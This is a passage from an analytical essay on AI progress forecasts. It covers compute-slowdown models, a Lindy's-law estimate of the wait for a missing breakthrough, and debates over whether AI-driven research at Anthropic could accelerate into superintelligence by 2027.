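|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 5× | 3× | 15× | 2.6 years |
| Compute slows, software unaffected | 2× | 3× | 6× | 3.9 years |
| Software slows too, because it depends on scale | 2× | 1.5× | 3× | 6.3 years |

Measured on a logarithmic scale, progress is a third slower in the second case and nearly 60% slower in the third. Someone who accepts claim (2), that recent gains come more from new methods than from more compute, has less reason to worry about a shortage of chips or money. For example, if software had been improving tenfold a year, the same fall in compute growth would slow progress by only 23%.

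How reassuring this is depends on where the methods come from. Scale-dependent innovations yield less when training runs stop growing, and researchers need compute to test new ideas. In the extreme case, software efficiency depends entirely on compute. If threefold growth in efficiency accompanies fivefold growth in compute, efficiency rises as compute to the power of 0.68, and doubling compute each year would multiply efficiency by about 1.6 a year. The 1.5 in the table is slightly below even this extreme case, and the truth probably lies between the second and third rows.

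Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a forecast on complete dependence. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is software efficiency, so the first equation makes the horizon a function of effective compute. The second says how fast researchers improve software. E is the compute they use for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better. (These letters have no connection with the ones in the scaling law.)

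Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of software, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate is constant only when A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so software growth settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If the growth rate of all compute is halved, both parts of effective compute grow half as fast, and so does the horizon if it is a power of effective compute.

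To test that last condition, the team compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since training methods are nearly the same within each family. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. One slope fitted both families fairly well, though the trend levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend, because models reach the harder milestone only after the slow period begins. Allowing for that levelling off also increased the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

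The assumption that only compute limits research has a fairly small effect on the model's results, since halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% when human labour is included. But the model implies that progress can't speed up unless compute growth does. That looks doubtful because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast without a matching rise in the growth of training compute. The finding could still fit the model if Anthropic had greatly expanded its compute for experiments.

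### Waiting for a new idea

Alexander also has an argument for readers who accept claim (4), that general AI needs ideas nobody has found. In May 2026 he used Lindy's law to estimate how long they should expect to wait. Under this rule of thumb, something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again.

The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the interval between two discoveries. Let a be the years since the last one and w the years until the next. The share of the interval that has already passed, a/(a + w), is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait exceeds t years only if that share is below a/(a + t), so

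P(wait > t) = a/(a + t)

The transformer appeared in 2017, so a is 9. The chance of waiting more than nine years for an equally large advance is 9/18, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance that the advance comes within three years. Alexander remarks that people who expect language models to suffice think general AI will come in about that time, so the need for a new idea is no reason to relax.

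| Size of the missing advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander works out the second and third rows. The other rows come from applying his formula to more discoveries on his list. The results depend heavily on judging the size of an idea that nobody has had yet. Wyeth, who expected several more insights to be necessary, could reasonably choose a lower row or assume that several ideas are needed. If two advances as large as the transformer are needed and researchers look for them independently, the chance of having both within three years is one in sixteen.

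The random-moment assumption is also doubtful, because people are most likely to ask when the next advance will come just after a discovery, when the formula works badly. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given even odds of another such advance by 2019.

The short-term estimate is still fairly robust. If advances of this size came at a constant average rate of one every nine years, the chance of one within three years would be 28%, close to Alexander's 25%. The two models differ much more on long waits, with the chance of waiting more than 27 years being 25% under Lindy's law and 5% at a constant rate. The argument therefore shows that general AI could need a new idea and still arrive soon, but it is little help in estimating a median date.

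Alexander answers two objections. The easiest discoveries may already be gone, but the number of researchers has grown enormously, which he thinks usually keeps the gaps between advances about constant. Five years also passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he argues that most of that time went on scaling up, so a company could give a new method huge amounts of compute straight away. I find the second answer less convincing if the new method needs different data or chips, since those would also take time to produce.

 

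### The case for a missing idea

The proofs weaken one argument for claim (4) but not others. Wyeth suggests that the missing functions may be efficient learning, from a few examples during a task, and continual learning, from one task to the next. A model's parameters stop changing when training ends. It can keep notes and reread them, as a new employee can read a predecessor's handbook, but someone who has done the job for a year knows more than the handbook contains. If people learn most of a job by doing it, a model that starts again from its notes every day may never do the whole job, even if it can prove many theorems. Sutskever similarly complains that models need far more practice than people do.

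Reliability may be another gap. In a debate with Cotra, published as Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute would make agents reliable without further innovation. He agreed that he would change his mind if an agent could dependably do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. These tasks are a fairer test than proving a theorem, because no program can check most of the steps they involve.

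The main reason for caution about such gaps is that people have misjudged them before. Wyeth first wrote that training a model to predict the next token made deliberation across tokens essentially impossible. Wyeth conceded the point after a commenter called hmys noted that a transformer can reuse, at each new token, the internal results it computed for earlier ones, so training rewards results that become useful much later. Another commenter, williawa, then identified a real limit of the design. Information passes through a fixed number of layers before the model produces a token, so the model can't think for longer unless it writes something down. Reasoning models get around this limit by writing, which didn't require replacing the transformer.

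Vladimir Nesov suggested in the same discussion that something similar could happen with continual learning. A model that can prepare its own data and run RL on a particular problem would have a clumsy but perhaps good enough substitute for continual learning until someone finds a better way. OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model shows that part of this is now feasible. However, the approach needs tasks that can be scored, and it may take thousands of GPU-hours to teach a model what a person learns in an afternoon.

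Claim (4) is therefore most plausible for work that is hard to check and depends on long experience, and least plausible for mathematics and programming. It would gain support if the gap between the two kinds of work did not narrow as companies trained models on more varied tasks.

### Research that speeds itself up

If AI systems do the research, better AI increases research effort, which in turn improves AI. Whether this loop accelerates depends on the returns to research, and the second equation from Whitfill and colleagues gives the threshold. If E stands for all research effort, the stock of computers is fixed, and effort doubles whenever software efficiency (A) doubles, then the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of software efficiency then takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller. The threshold is therefore λ/β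 = 1, where doubling research effort eventually produces exactly one doubling of software efficiency.

If β is 1 and λ is 1.3, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than three years, so it must stop applying before then. If λ is 0.64, each doubling takes 28% longer than the one before, and the feedback loop weakens.

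Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, just under the threshold. That figure assumes that labour and experiment compute grow together. Labour has a weight of about 0.67, so the ratio falls to 0.64 if only labour grows. The loop could still accelerate if each doubling of efficiency produced more than about 1.6 doublings of useful labour. This is possible because better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous.

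Davidson splits the loop into three links: higher capability must produce more research labour, more labour must produce more total effort despite the need for experiments, and more effort must produce higher capability. He thinks METR's report shows the first link to be much stronger than he had believed, but it barely changed his view of the second. The report is evidence against the most extreme bottleneck, in which extra labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster. It does not test the milder one that he finds more plausible, in which compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. He concludes that it "could still go either way."

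Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a bolder conclusion from the same report, in four steps:

1. Anthropic's capabilities are improving twice as fast, mostly because of AI.
2. Training compute has not sped up, so software must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Cotra uses 2 to 3.
3. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software speeds up only as the square root of labour. Labour must then have risen by a factor of 4 to 9.
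4. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the new pace takes still more, perhaps 10 times the labour.

This is close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally. Cotra writes that if researchers keep speeding up as models improve, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

The forecast depends mostly on the third step, where two different assumptions fit the 2026 figures but give very different results for 2027. Under a square-root rule, which has no ceiling, a hundred times the labour would make software progress ten times as fast. If AI instead speeds up 44% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, even infinitely fast AI would raise the total speed-up only from 1.7 to 1.8.

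Anthropic may also have given its researchers more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to expand its compute for experiments in proportion. He uses a formula in which software progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and on research compute to the power of 0.45. Tripling the pace takes 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only three times as much if research compute also triples. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. If so, AI has made Anthropic's progress less than 1.5 times as fast, compared with the 1.7 in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from incentives, and the figures that could confirm it are not public.

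Parallel work also has limits. Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain in labour means one person who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten people would achieve less, because they duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results, and she doubts that Anthropic could have matched such a gain by hiring any number of people. Running more copies of a model is closer to hiring. If λ is 0.5 for such copies, ten times as many make research only 3.2 times as fast. A three-month training run also holds up a thousand researchers as long as it holds up ten, and there may be no quicker way to find out whether scale-dependent methods work.

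Patel thinks these obstacles matter less because AI research resembles the mathematics that models have just mastered. Companies want methods that make training more efficient, even if nobody understands them, so a system that keeps combining known ideas and testing them could make a lot of progress. His example is the transformer, which relies mainly on attention, a method other researchers were already using before 2017. But a proof checker gives a clear result within hours, while a training experiment gives a noisy result that may not hold at larger scale. Models that had not seen the answer did poorly at that kind of task in Epoch AI's October test.

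Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Even their simplest method, which assumes the recent pace continues without further acceleration, gives a date in the second half of 2027. Their methods give similar dates partly because most start from the same recent data on Anthropic.

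In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, and the economist Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Their forecasts for 2027 are easier to test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
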